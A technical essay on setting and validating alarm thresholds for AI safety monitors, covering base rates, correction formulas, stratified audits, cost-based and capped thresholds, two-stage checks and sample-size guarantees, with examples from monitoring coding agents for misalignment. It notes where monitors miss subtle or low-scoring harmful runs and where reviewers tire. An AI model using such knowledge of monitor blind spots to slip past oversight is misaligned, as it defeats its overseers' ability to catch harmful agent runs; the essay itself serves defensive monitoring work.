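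Borderline cases are a particular problem because they tend to score high. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest check the labeling model's false positives, they mostly find content that nearly breaks the rules. Settling on a written definition with worked examples before measuring error rates at least ensures that the base rate and the error rates refer to the same thing.

### What an alarm rate reveals

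Once the unit and the definition are fixed, the easiest number to obtain is the alarm rate, the share of all cases that raise an alarm. It has two parts, one from harmful cases and one from benign ones:

alarm rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If harmful cases are rare, the false positive rate is at most slightly above the alarm rate, because there can't be more false alarms than total alarms.

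OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (2026) reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of runs by the company's own coding agents. If there were 20 million runs, the alarm rate was 0.005%, or one in 20,000, and the false positive rate for these alerts can't have been much higher. That is a twentieth of the example monitor's rate. This upper limit applies only to a threshold set at moderate severity, and it would be higher if the threshold also let in milder alerts.

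The alarm rate puts no such limit on sensitivity. As with Snowflake's 21 confirmed sessions, even 1,000 correct alerts could be most of the harmful runs or a small fraction of them. OpenAI also found that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own. This is mild evidence of good sensitivity, but employees mostly notice conspicuous misbehavior, and a monitor probably detects mostly that too, so both could miss a subtle problem.

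### Correcting the alarm rate

An operator who has measured both error rates on a test set can solve the equation for the base rate. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides leaves

alarm rate − false positive rate = base rate × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

and therefore

base rate = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' work.

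The correction works well when cases are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier that labeled 26.1% of the add-on skills it examined for AI agents as vulnerable. Correcting for the classifier's 82.5% sensitivity and 5.8% false positive rate changes the figure only to 26.5%, because the missed vulnerable skills and the false alarms nearly cancel out.

For rare cases the correction is fragile. Suppose the example monitor raises an alarm on 0.15% of runs and has a sensitivity of 80%.

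| False positive rate | Implied base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 0.16% | Below zero |

If the false positive rate is 0.14% instead of 0.10%, the implied base rate is only a fifth as large. A test on 10,000 benign cases is too small to distinguish these rates reliably. It would produce about 10 false alarms at the lower rate and 14 at the higher one, and a monitor with the higher rate would produce 10 or fewer about one time in six. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the true sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the implied base rate would rise only from 0.06% to 0.08%.

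The correction doesn't work for consumer chat. Only 8 of the example monitor's 1,008 alarms per million chats are true, so the estimate depends on a surplus of 8 alarms over the expected number of false ones. If the engineer believed the false positive rate was 0.101% when it was really 0.100%, the expected number of false alarms would rise by 10 to about 1,010, which is more than the total number of alarms, and the implied base rate would be negative.

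The formula also breaks down when a monitor barely distinguishes harmful cases from benign ones. Its denominator is then close to zero, and the margin of error can grow sharply (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case, a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while people who read them found 23 distinct defects. With an alarm rate of zero, the formula can't give a base rate above zero, whatever the error rates. The language model that judged the conversations often identified defects, but the engineers had connected the final check only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so nothing the judge wrote could raise an alarm.

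Zhang and colleagues also point out that every number in the formula must use the same unit. They estimate that their check caught about a fifth of the problems, but they counted recurring patterns of failure rather than single conversations. Combining that fifth with an alarm rate of 10% per conversation would suggest that about half of all conversations were defective. They treat this as a rough illustration, since the check could catch a quite different share of defective conversations.

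One way to avoid this fragility is to apply the correction only where cases are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) does this when searching police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy. About one report in 1,000 is a true case, so the paper corrects the count only within a group of reports where the classifier's positive rate is about a thousand times higher. The equivalent for an AI monitor would be to correct the count only among high-scoring runs, but harmful runs with low scores would then need to be counted separately.

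### Reading more of the high scores

People can also estimate the base rate directly by reading a random sample of runs, though it will contain few harmful ones. If one coding-agent run in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 will contain three harmful runs on average, and about one such sample in 20 will contain none.

They can do much better by reading more of the runs with high scores. Suppose they divide a million runs into three bands by the example monitor's score and read 1,000 from each.

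| Score | Runs | Harmful runs | Harmful runs found, on average | Runs that each reading represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.09 | 1,799 | 800 | 445 | 1.8 |
| 2.33 to 3.09 | 9,136 | 145 | 16 | 9.1 |
| Below 2.33 | 989,065 | 55 | 0.06 | 989 |

Because the sampling was uneven, a simple count would suggest that 15% of runs are harmful. To correct for this, the reviewers weight each harmful run they find by the number of runs it represents. The top band contributes about 800 and the middle band about 145. In most audits the bottom band contributes nothing, so the estimate is about 945 harmful runs per million, close to the true 1,000. The reviewers can also estimate sensitivity from the same sample, since it includes harmful runs that raised no alarm.

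About one audit in 18 will turn up a harmful run in the bottom band. That run counts as 989, and the estimate jumps to more than 1,900. These jumps keep the estimate correct on average over many audits, but they are unsettling for anyone who has only one. The typical error is still about 240 harmful runs per million, compared with 580 for a random sample of the same size. Reading 2,000 runs from the bottom band, 700 from the middle and 300 from the top would reduce it to about 180. The top band needs fewer readings because harmful runs are so common there that a few hundred are enough to estimate their rate.

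Pinterest samples this way every day. It chooses items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, and adds a small constant so that even the least suspicious item has some chance. Dobi and colleagues report that including the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times for three kinds of forbidden content. In their simulation, it narrowed the margin of error by almost half. But when they raised the risk score to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample on the most suspicious items, the margin became nearly three times as wide as with the plain score. This happened because a few low-scoring violations carried very large weights. When the risk score got worse, the estimate stayed correct on average, but the margin widened by up to 63%.

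Reweighting can't fix mistakes by the people or models that label the sample, and in the lowest band it magnifies them. If a reviewer wrongly calls one benign run there harmful, the estimate rises by 989, as it would for a real case. Careful readers disagree, as they did when two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but both found defects in only 8 of the same conversations. Pinterest has experts check the violations that most affect an estimate before it accepts a sudden rise as real. In an audit of agent runs, a second reader is most valuable for the few low-scoring runs that the first reader called harmful.

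## Choosing between missed cases and false alarms

An operator who knows the base rate and the monitor's error rates still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional harmful case caught. One approach is to assign a harm value to each kind of error and pick the threshold with the lowest total harm. Many operators instead limit one error rate, flag as many cases as reviewers have time to check, or add up the error rates with fixed weights. Operators who use these shortcuts don't have to state how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, but each shortcut implies a ratio between the two, and that ratio changes with the base rate.

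### The threshold with the lowest cost

Suppose that a case with a certain score has a probability p of being harmful. Raising an alarm is a mistake only if the case is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Letting the case through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so that costs p × the cost of a miss. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

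The left side is the odds that the case is harmful. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before anyone saw the score multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio. Moving the prior odds to the right side gives the cost rule, which is to raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio of the score > (odds of benign to harmful) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. The coding agents have 999 benign runs for each harmful one, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 999/100, or about 10, to justify an alarm. In consumer chat, where the ratio of benign to harmful is 99,999 to 1, it has to exceed 99,999/100, or about 1,000. The example monitor's likelihood ratio passes 10 at a score of about 2.55, and setting the threshold there gives the coding agents a sensitivity of 92% and a false positive rate of 0.54%. It passes 1,000 at about 3.72, and that threshold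 gives consumer chat a sensitivity of 58% and a false positive rate of 0.01%.

The next table shows what each threshold would cost per million cases, with one false alarm as the unit of cost.

| Threshold | Coding agents: missed | False alarms | Total cost | Consumer chat: missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 84 | 5,400 | 13,800 | 0.8 | 5,400 | 5,500 |
| 3.09 | 200 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
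| 3.72 | 417 | 100 | 41,800 | 4.2 | 100 | 520 |
| No alarms at all | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

Using the coding agents' threshold in consumer chat would make the combined loss from missed cases and false alarms more than ten times as large as it would be with the right threshold. Even 3.09, the threshold from the test set, makes the monitor worse than having no monitor in consumer chat, because it produces 1,000 false alarms to catch eight harmful chats, and catching eight justifies only 800.

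For this monitor, the best threshold rises by 0.59 each time the base rate falls by a factor of ten, and falls by the same amount each time a miss becomes ten times as bad relative to a false alarm. If a miss in consumer chat were as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the best threshold there would also be 2.55.

The cost rule sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which amounts to a single score threshold only if the ratio keeps rising with the score. For the rival monitor, whose harmful scores cluster around 3.11, the rule would raise alarms in consumer chat only for scores between about 3.75 and 4.54. An operator who gets this result should probably distrust the fitted curves before leaving the highest scores unflagged.

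### Estimating the cost of a miss

A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often good enough. This helps because, as Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) point out in *Imbalanced classification*, assigning values to these errors is sometimes difficult or even immoral. If a miss among the coding agents is really as bad as 100 false alarms and the operator assumes 50 or 200, the total harm from misses and false alarms rises by only 6% or 7%. If the operator assumes 10, it rises by about 60%, and if the operator assumes 1,000, it nearly doubles.

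Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, goes further, arguing that it is enough to know which error is more important to avoid. That seems too optimistic for rare harms, because an operator also needs to know, at least to the right order of magnitude, how much worse one error is than the other. Everyone may agree that a miss is worse than a false alarm, but the coding agents' threshold is 3.14 if a miss is 10 times worse and 1.96 if it is 1,000 times worse.

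It can be easier to ask how many cases someone would check to find one real one than to ask how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor should order a biopsy when the risk is above 10%, the threshold probability. At that risk there are nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an engineer who would read up to 101 runs to find one harmful run treats a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm, and has a threshold probability of about 1%. This probability is the same for the coding agents and consumer chat, but cases reach it at a different score in each.

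The question has to be about the weakest alarms, not the average alarm. At the coding agents' threshold of 2.55, about 15% of all alarms are for harmful runs, but a run that only just raises an alarm has a 1% chance of being harmful. *A Prognostic Model for Critically Ill Children* has a similar gap. It proposes sending children to a high-acuity ward if their predicted risk of death is at least 7.5%, which means accepting about 12 unnecessary placements for each correct one among children right at that cutoff. Among all the children sent there, the paper's expected ratio is no more than five to one.

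How bad a miss is depends on how much harm an alarm would have prevented. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If it prevents 10% of heart attacks, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, the drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, that threshold falls to 5%. An alarm that reaches an engineer after an agent has deleted files prevents less harm than one that blocks the command, so it warrants a higher threshold.

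The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Closing someone's account by mistake is much worse than making an agent try another command. With human reviewers, the harm may also grow with the number of alarms. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command while working with a coding agent. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers of alarms tire in the same way, each additional false alarm makes them a little more likely to dismiss a true one, so assuming a fixed harm per false alarm underestimates the total.

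### Net benefit

Medical researchers often apply the cost rule in a form called net benefit, which counts everything in correctly identified cases:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold probability, or the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which is 0.01 in the example. At a threshold of 2.55, the monitor's net benefit among the coding agents is 862 per million runs, equivalent to catching 862 of the 1,000 harmful runs with no false alarms. The other 138 are the total cost in the table above, 13,800 false alarms, converted to misses. Because net benefit is the number of harmful runs minus this converted cost, the threshold with the highest net benefit is always the one with the lowest expected cost.

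Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero, so a monitor with a negative net benefit is worse than no monitor. Net benefit is positive only when the positive predictive value is higher than the threshold probability. In consumer chat at an alarm threshold of 3.09, the predictive value is 0.8% and the threshold probability is 1%, so the monitor's net benefit is negative, at −2 per million. An alarm threshold can have a positive net benefit without being the best one, as 3.09 does for the coding agents, where the net benefit is 790.

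A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, so people who disagree about how to weigh missed cases against false alarms can see whether their disagreement affects the choice. In the prostate example, Vickers and colleagues consider any threshold probability above 20% unreasonable. Their hypothetical prediction model has a higher net benefit than biopsying every patient, except at threshold probabilities below 2% or 3%, which they think would be hard to justify for such an invasive procedure. Doctors who disagree about the exact threshold can therefore still agree to use the model.

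### Limiting one kind of error

Many operators cap the false positive rate and maximize sensitivity under that cap, so they don't have to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the idea for hypothesis testing. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) applies to classifiers, the best decision rule under a cap is a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. For the example monitor, this means using the lowest threshold that satisfies the cap, which is 3.09 for a cap of 0.1%.

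Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, recommends such limits for medical screening because some harms, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify precisely. A cap on false alarms is also practical because engineers can set it from benign cases alone, which are plentiful, without knowing the base rate. It also limits how often the monitor flags innocent users, regardless of how many attackers there are. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use nearly the same rule for Anthropic's classifiers. They set several thresholds so that 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with an AI assistant, would raise an alarm.

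The cap is hard to choose. In hypothesis testing it is usually 5%, which *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes as a longstanding convention. In consumer chat, a 5% cap would allow 50,000 false alarms per million chats. A cap also doesn't account for how much sensitivity the operator could gain by relaxing it slightly. Among the coding agents, going from 0.1% to 0.54% would catch 116 more harmful runs per million, with about 38 additional false alarms for each. That is well worth it if one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. A cap also makes two nearly identical monitors look very different if one is just above it and the other just below. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used hard cutoffs for false positive rates when comparing probes for Gemini, but found these jumps too confusing.

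An operator can instead set a minimum sensitivity. To catch 95% of harmful cases, the example monitor needs a threshold of 2.29, which gives a false positive rate of 1.1%. To catch 99%, it needs a threshold of 1.60, which raises the false positive rate to 5.4%, about five times as high. A minimum sensitivity is reasonable where a miss would be a disaster, or where false alarms do little harm because another check follows. But it is only as reliable as the harmful cases used to set the threshold. If real attackers write prompts that score lower than the test prompts, sensitivity will fall below the minimum, and the operator won't be able to tell from the alarm rate.

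### Filling the reviewers' time

If people have to read every alarm, the number they can read may determine the threshold. The operator ranks cases by score and sends reviewers as many from the top as they have time to read. This method requires no labeled cases and never overloads the reviewers. When reviewers' time is the limit, it also catches as many harmful cases as possible, provided the likelihood ratio rises with the score.

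Suppose reviewers can read 500 alarms per million cases. The threshold for the coding agents is then about 4.0, and the monitor catches 47% of harmful runs. In consumer chat the threshold is about 3.3, and the monitor catches 74% of harmful chats. The threshold is lower in consumer chat because harm is rarer there, so harmful cases use up less of the reviewers' capacity. The cost rule would instead set a higher threshold where harm is rarer. With the same capacity, a wave of attacks that made harmful runs ten times as common among the coding agents would raise their threshold to about 5.6, and the monitor would catch only 5% of those runs.

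The operator can use the cost rule to check whether the review capacity is sensible. For the coding agents, the rule gives about 6,300 alarms per million runs, but reviewers can read only 500. The next run in line has about a 75% chance of being harmful, which is a very strong reason to hire more reviewers or add an automatic check. In consumer chat, the rule gives only about 105 alarms, and reading another 395 to fill the capacity would not be worth the reviewers' time.

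Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, studied limited capacity using a hypothetical model that decides who gets an intensive-care bed. A hard limit, such as three available beds, reduces the net benefit the hospital can achieve. The hospital can recover some of it by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, though each false positive then does more harm. A company could do something similar by calling in engineers from other teams only for the cases its monitor scores highest.

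### Youden's index

Researchers who want a threshold without stating costs, caps or capacities often choose the one that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or equivalently sensitivity minus the false positive rate. The index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, because beyond that point each gain in sensitivity brings a larger increase in the false positive rate. For the example monitor, this threshold is 1.97, halfway between the centers of the two bell curves, with a sensitivity of 97.5% and a false positive rate of 2.5%. In consumer chat, it would produce about 24,700 false alarms per million chats and catch fewer than ten harmful ones.

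Youden's original article stated that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits shows that this is true only when half of all cases are positive. The index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve, which is the likelihood ratio, equals 1. The cost rule calls for that threshold only if the ratio of a miss's harm to a false alarm's harm equals the ratio of benign to harmful cases. The index therefore gives one missed patient the weight of three false alarms if a quarter of patients have a disease, but only a third of the weight of one false alarm if three-quarters have it. It is hard to see why a doctor's priorities should reverse as a disease becomes more common. The index gives a miss the weight of 999 false alarms for the coding agents and 99,999 for consumer chat.

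*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) provides data for comparing three of these rules on the same patients. The researchers tested an alert on 93,773 emergency visits, of which 0.38% involved severe sepsis or septic shock. Clinicians had asked for 80% sensitivity and fewer than 15 false alerts a day.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate | False alerts per day | Positive predictive value |
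|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 80% on sensitivity | 80.1% | 5.8% | 12 | 4.9% |
| Capacity for 15 false alerts a day | 85.2% | 7.3% | 15 | 4.2% |
| Youden's index | 89.2% | 9.9% | 20 | 3.3% |

Moving from the sensitivity floor to the capacity limit would have produced about 75 more false alerts for each additional patient found. Moving from there to Youden's threshold would have produced about 170 more for each additional patient. The second move still raises Youden's index because the index weights one missed patient as heavily as 265 false alerts, the ratio of visits without sepsis to visits with it. That weighting might be reasonable for a deadly illness, but it comes from the base rate and not from anyone's judgment. Youden's threshold would also have produced a third more alerts than the clinicians' limit.

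Smits still accepts the index where a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, because a sensitive test is desirable there. The equivalent for AI monitors is a cheap first screen that passes suspicious cases to another check.

### The base rate hidden in fixed weights

Engineers who compare many monitors often combine error rates into one number. Kramár and colleagues choose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted average, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate in ordinary traffic and 5 on the miss rate, because they want the probe to flag almost no ordinary requests. These weights apply to rates, which are shares of two groups of very different sizes, so they don't make one false alarm ten times worse than one miss.

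The expected cost of a threshold, by comparison, is

(1 − base rate) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm + base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss

Matching the two expressions term by term gives

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (odds of benign to harmful) × 5/50

The weights imply that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and as bad as 10,000 false alarms at 1 in 100,000. A false alarm would be ten times worse than a miss only in a test set where half the items are harmful. For the example monitor, these weights would give a threshold of 2.55 in every population.

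Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, which led to extremely high miss rates, and then raised it to 5. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this change meant treating a miss as being as bad as 100 false alarms instead of 20. They may well have arrived at sensible weights by looking at the results, but someone who used the same weights on traffic with a different base rate would be equating a miss with a different number of false alarms.

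They also use a weight of 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. They consider an occasional false alarm on these acceptable. The weight affects how they rank probes but not the thresholds, because their validation data contains no hard negatives. The weight has the same problem. If fewer than about one in 26 benign requests is a hard negative, each false alarm on a hard negative counts for more than one on an ordinary request, not less.

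Smits points out that any threshold is the best one for some cost ratio. The operator can therefore check any rule by working out the ratio it implies and asking whether anyone would defend that ratio. The ratios for the example monitor are as follows.

| Rule | Threshold | Implied cost of a miss in false alarms, coding agents | The same, consumer chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for 500 alarms per million | 4.0 or 3.3 | 0.3 | 540 |
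| False positive rate of at most 0.1% | 3.09 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Weights of 50 and 5 | 2.55 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 2.29 | 280 | 28,000 |
| Youden's index | 1.97 | 999 | 99,999 |

### Adding a second check

A second check changes the best threshold for the monitor because an alarm no longer has to lead straight to a block or a human reviewer. Suppose the monitor's threshold is 2.0, where it catches 97.3% of harmful cases and flags 2.3% of benign ones. Another model then examines every flagged case. It catches 90% of the harmful cases it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. Only cases that both of them flag count as final alarms, so

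overall sensitivity = 0.973 × 0.90 ≈ 88%

overall false positive rate = 0.0228 × 0.01 ≈ 0.023%

To get the same false positive rate with the monitor alone, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 3.51, where the monitor catches only 66% of harmful cases.

The cost rule can show how low the first threshold should be. Let a be the share of harmful cases that the second check catches, b the share of benign cases that it flags, and c the cost of running it once. Sending a case on to the second check is worthwhile when

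likelihood ratio of the score > (odds of benign to harmful) × (c + b × cost of a false alarm) / (a × cost of a miss − c)

If the second check costs nothing to run, the required likelihood ratio is smaller by a factor of a/b, which is 90 here. With a miss still as bad as 100 final false alarms, the first thresholds become:

| | Coding agents | Consumer chat |
|---|---|---|
| No second check | 2.55 | 3.72 |
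| Second check costs a tenth of a false alarm | 2.02 | 3.19 |
| Second check costs nothing | 1.41 | 2.58 |

Cunningham and colleagues set their first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing, and about 10% of traffic goes on to a second classifier that uses more compute.

But a second check that can overrule any alarm also discards some harmful cases that the monitor correctly flagged. Among the coding agents, it discards 10% of the harmful runs that the monitor flags, including those with very high scores. If each check counts as a tenth of a false alarm, the total loss is about 15,000 per million runs, more than the 13,800 for a single threshold of 2.55.

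Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the probe two thresholds. A case below the lower threshold goes through, a case above the upper one counts as harmful immediately, and a language model checks only the cases in between. In the example, the upper threshold should be about 3.1, because a run that scores higher is suspicious enough to justify an alarm even if the second check would have cleared it. Sending only runs that score between 2.02 and 3.1 to the second check catches about 95% of harmful runs with a false positive rate of 0.12%, and reduces total cost to 7,800.

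### When two checks make the same mistakes

All of these figures assume that the checks err independently. The more false alarms they share, the fewer the second check removes. The next table again uses a single first threshold of 2.0 and assumes that the two checks together still catch 88% of harmful cases.

| Share of the monitor's false alarms that the second check also flags | Overall false positive rate | Sensitivity of one threshold with the same false positive rate |
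|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.023% | 66% |
| 5% | 0.11% | 81% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 86% |
| 44% | 1% | 95% |

When the second check flags 10% of the monitor's false alarms, it works only slightly better than raising the monitor's threshold would. In the last row, the monitor has already flagged every benign case that the second check would flag, so the operator would do better without the second check.

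Checks that examine different evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate text classifiers pick up complementary signals. Anthropic's two-pass classifier for coding agents gives both passes the same input and changes only the final instruction. According to its published error rates, the second pass flags about 5% of the benign actions that the first pass flagged and about 89% of the harmful ones.

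Shared misses do little damage when an alarm requires both checks to agree. In the example, overall sensitivity would be between 87% and 90% however much the misses overlapped. Shared misses matter much more when the second check is a backup meant to catch what the first one missed. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers shows how weak such a backup can be. The company's classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and allowed 116. The testers refused 137 of the 937, or about 15%, but only 6 of the 116, or about 5%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the commands it allowed.

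## Fixing the threshold from a limited sample

So far, the example's thresholds have come from two bell curves with known centers and widths. A real operator has only the scores of a limited number of cases and has to estimate the threshold from them.

Suppose the operator has chosen a false positive rate of 0.1%. The engineer first finishes the monitor, including its prompt and the rule that combines scores within a run, because any later change would alter the scores. Next, the engineer gathers a calibration sample of benign cases that were not used in training. A probe tends to score its benign training examples unusually low, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new cases. The engineer scores the calibration sample, sets the threshold so that 0.1% of the cases score above it, and then counts the alarms on a separate set of benign cases. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and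 colleagues, 2026) recommends much the same order for email filters, and recommends collecting a fresh sample after any change to the model or prompt.

In a calibration sample of 1,000 cases, 0.1% is one case, so the threshold is the second-highest score. That score varies from sample to sample, and for the example monitor it would lie between 2.54 and 3.49 in 95% of samples. A threshold of 2.54 gives a false positive rate of 0.56% and a sensitivity of 92%, while a threshold of 3.49 gives 0.024% and 67%. In about three samples out of four, the actual false positive rate would be above the intended 0.1%.

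With more data, the false positive rate exceeds its target by a smaller margin, but it still does so often. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated 1,000 datasets with about 500 benign cases each. For each dataset, it chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the benign cases raised an alarm. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false positive rate below 5%.

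### What a clean test proves

The final test also needs a large sample. Suppose none of 3,000 benign test cases raises an alarm. If the true false positive rate were 0.1%, each case would have a 99.9% chance of passing, and the chance of all 3,000 passing would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, but can't say that it is below 0.01%. In general, if none of n cases raises an alarm, the engineer can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If some cases do raise an alarm, the engineer needs a larger sample to reach the same conclusion.

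| False alarms in the test | Benign cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

The example monitor raised 10 false alarms on the 10,000 benign cases in the test set used to introduce it. On that evidence alone, its false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, or about 480 to 1,840 false alarms per million consumer chats.

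Repeating the test until a monitor passes defeats the test's purpose. A monitor with a true alarm rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of raising no alarm in 3,000 cases. An engineer who tries ten such monitors, each on a fresh sample, has a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them pass.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The engineer can allow for sampling error when choosing the threshold. The simplest way is to use the highest score in the benign sample. Let q be the score that exactly 0.1% of all benign cases exceed. The false positive rate is too high only if the threshold is below q. Since the threshold is the highest of n scores, this happens only if all n of them are below q. Each has a 99.9% chance of that, so if the cases are independent,

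probability that the false positive rate exceeds 0.1% = 0.999^n

The probability 0.999^n is at most 5% when n is at least log(0.05) / log(0.999), which rounds up to 2,995 cases. A limit of 1% would require 299 cases, and 0.01% would require 29,956. The engineer doesn't have to assume that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

The highest score is usually a stricter threshold than necessary. With 2,995 cases, the example's threshold would typically be about 3.50, where sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%. A larger sample lets the engineer move down the list. If the threshold is the r-th highest score, the false positive rate exceeds a limit α only if fewer than r calibration scores fall in the top α of all benign scores. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so

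probability that the false positive rate exceeds α = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1)

Tong and colleagues published this rule for Neyman–Pearson classification. The engineer uses the largest r that keeps the probability at or below 5%. Typical results for the example monitor with a limit of 0.1% are as follows.

| Benign cases | Threshold | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | Highest score | 0.023% | 67% |
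| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.047% | 73% |
| 30,000 | 21st highest | 0.069% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.084% | 78% |

Conformal methods reach a weaker guarantee with fewer cases. If a new benign case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With 999 calibration cases, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, so raising an alarm only above all 999 gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. The usual way to write this is as a conformal p-value,

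p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

with an alarm whenever p is at most α. Bista and colleagues use several limits on the same p-value, sending emails to an analyst at 0.10 and blocking them at 0.005. The p-value is not the probability that a case is benign, which also depends on the base rate.

The 0.1% false alarm rate from 999 cases is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. In 37% of those samples, the threshold would give a rate above 0.1%. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare limiting the average rate with a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit in, say, 95% of samples. When they monitored solutions to math problems, the average version caught more of the wrong ones. They suggest the stricter version where exceeding the limit even once would be serious and there is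 enough data. For a monitor that can close accounts, the stricter version seems worth the extra 2,000 benign cases it needs.

Some valid guarantees are too loose for rare alarms. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) uses the plain quantile of m benign scores as the threshold and adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) to the false positive rate, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, fourteen times the limit of 0.1%. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million cases. The margin is wide because the formula covers every possible threshold at once, including those in the middle of the scores, where sampling error is largest.

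All these methods assume that the calibration cases represent the benign cases the monitor will process in use, which has not always been true of deployed monitors. The average guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new ones would not change their statistics. The stricter guarantee also requires the cases to be independent. If 3,000 runs come from 30 users, one user with unusual work could account for a hundred of the highest scores, so the sample contains much less information than 3,000 independent runs would.

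Gao therefore counts distinct tasks, not repeated attempts at them. One of Gao's tests, on a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent benign tasks for calibration. Even a limit of 10% requires 29, and a limit of 5% requires 59. Gao set no threshold for that monitor, although its AUROC was 0.87.

### Estimating sensitivity from a few harmful examples

The same arithmetic applies to harmful cases, which are much harder to collect. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 harmful examples, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 250 examples. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents missed 17% of 52 real cases, which gives an interval of 9% to 30% for its true miss rate. Its false positive rate of 0.4% was measured on 10,000 actions, so that interval is only about 0.3% to 0.5%.

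An operator who needs a minimum sensitivity can use the lowest of n harmful scores as the threshold. Guaranteeing 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence takes 59 examples, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. For the example monitor this threshold would typically be about 1.66, with a false positive rate of 4.8%, compared with 1.1% if the operator knew the harmful curve exactly.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a paper on AI models that control robots, applies binomial tests to both error rates. It keeps only the thresholds that pass both tests and picks the one that catches the most failures in time. If no threshold passes, it sets none, and the operator learns that the monitor is too weak or the sample too small.

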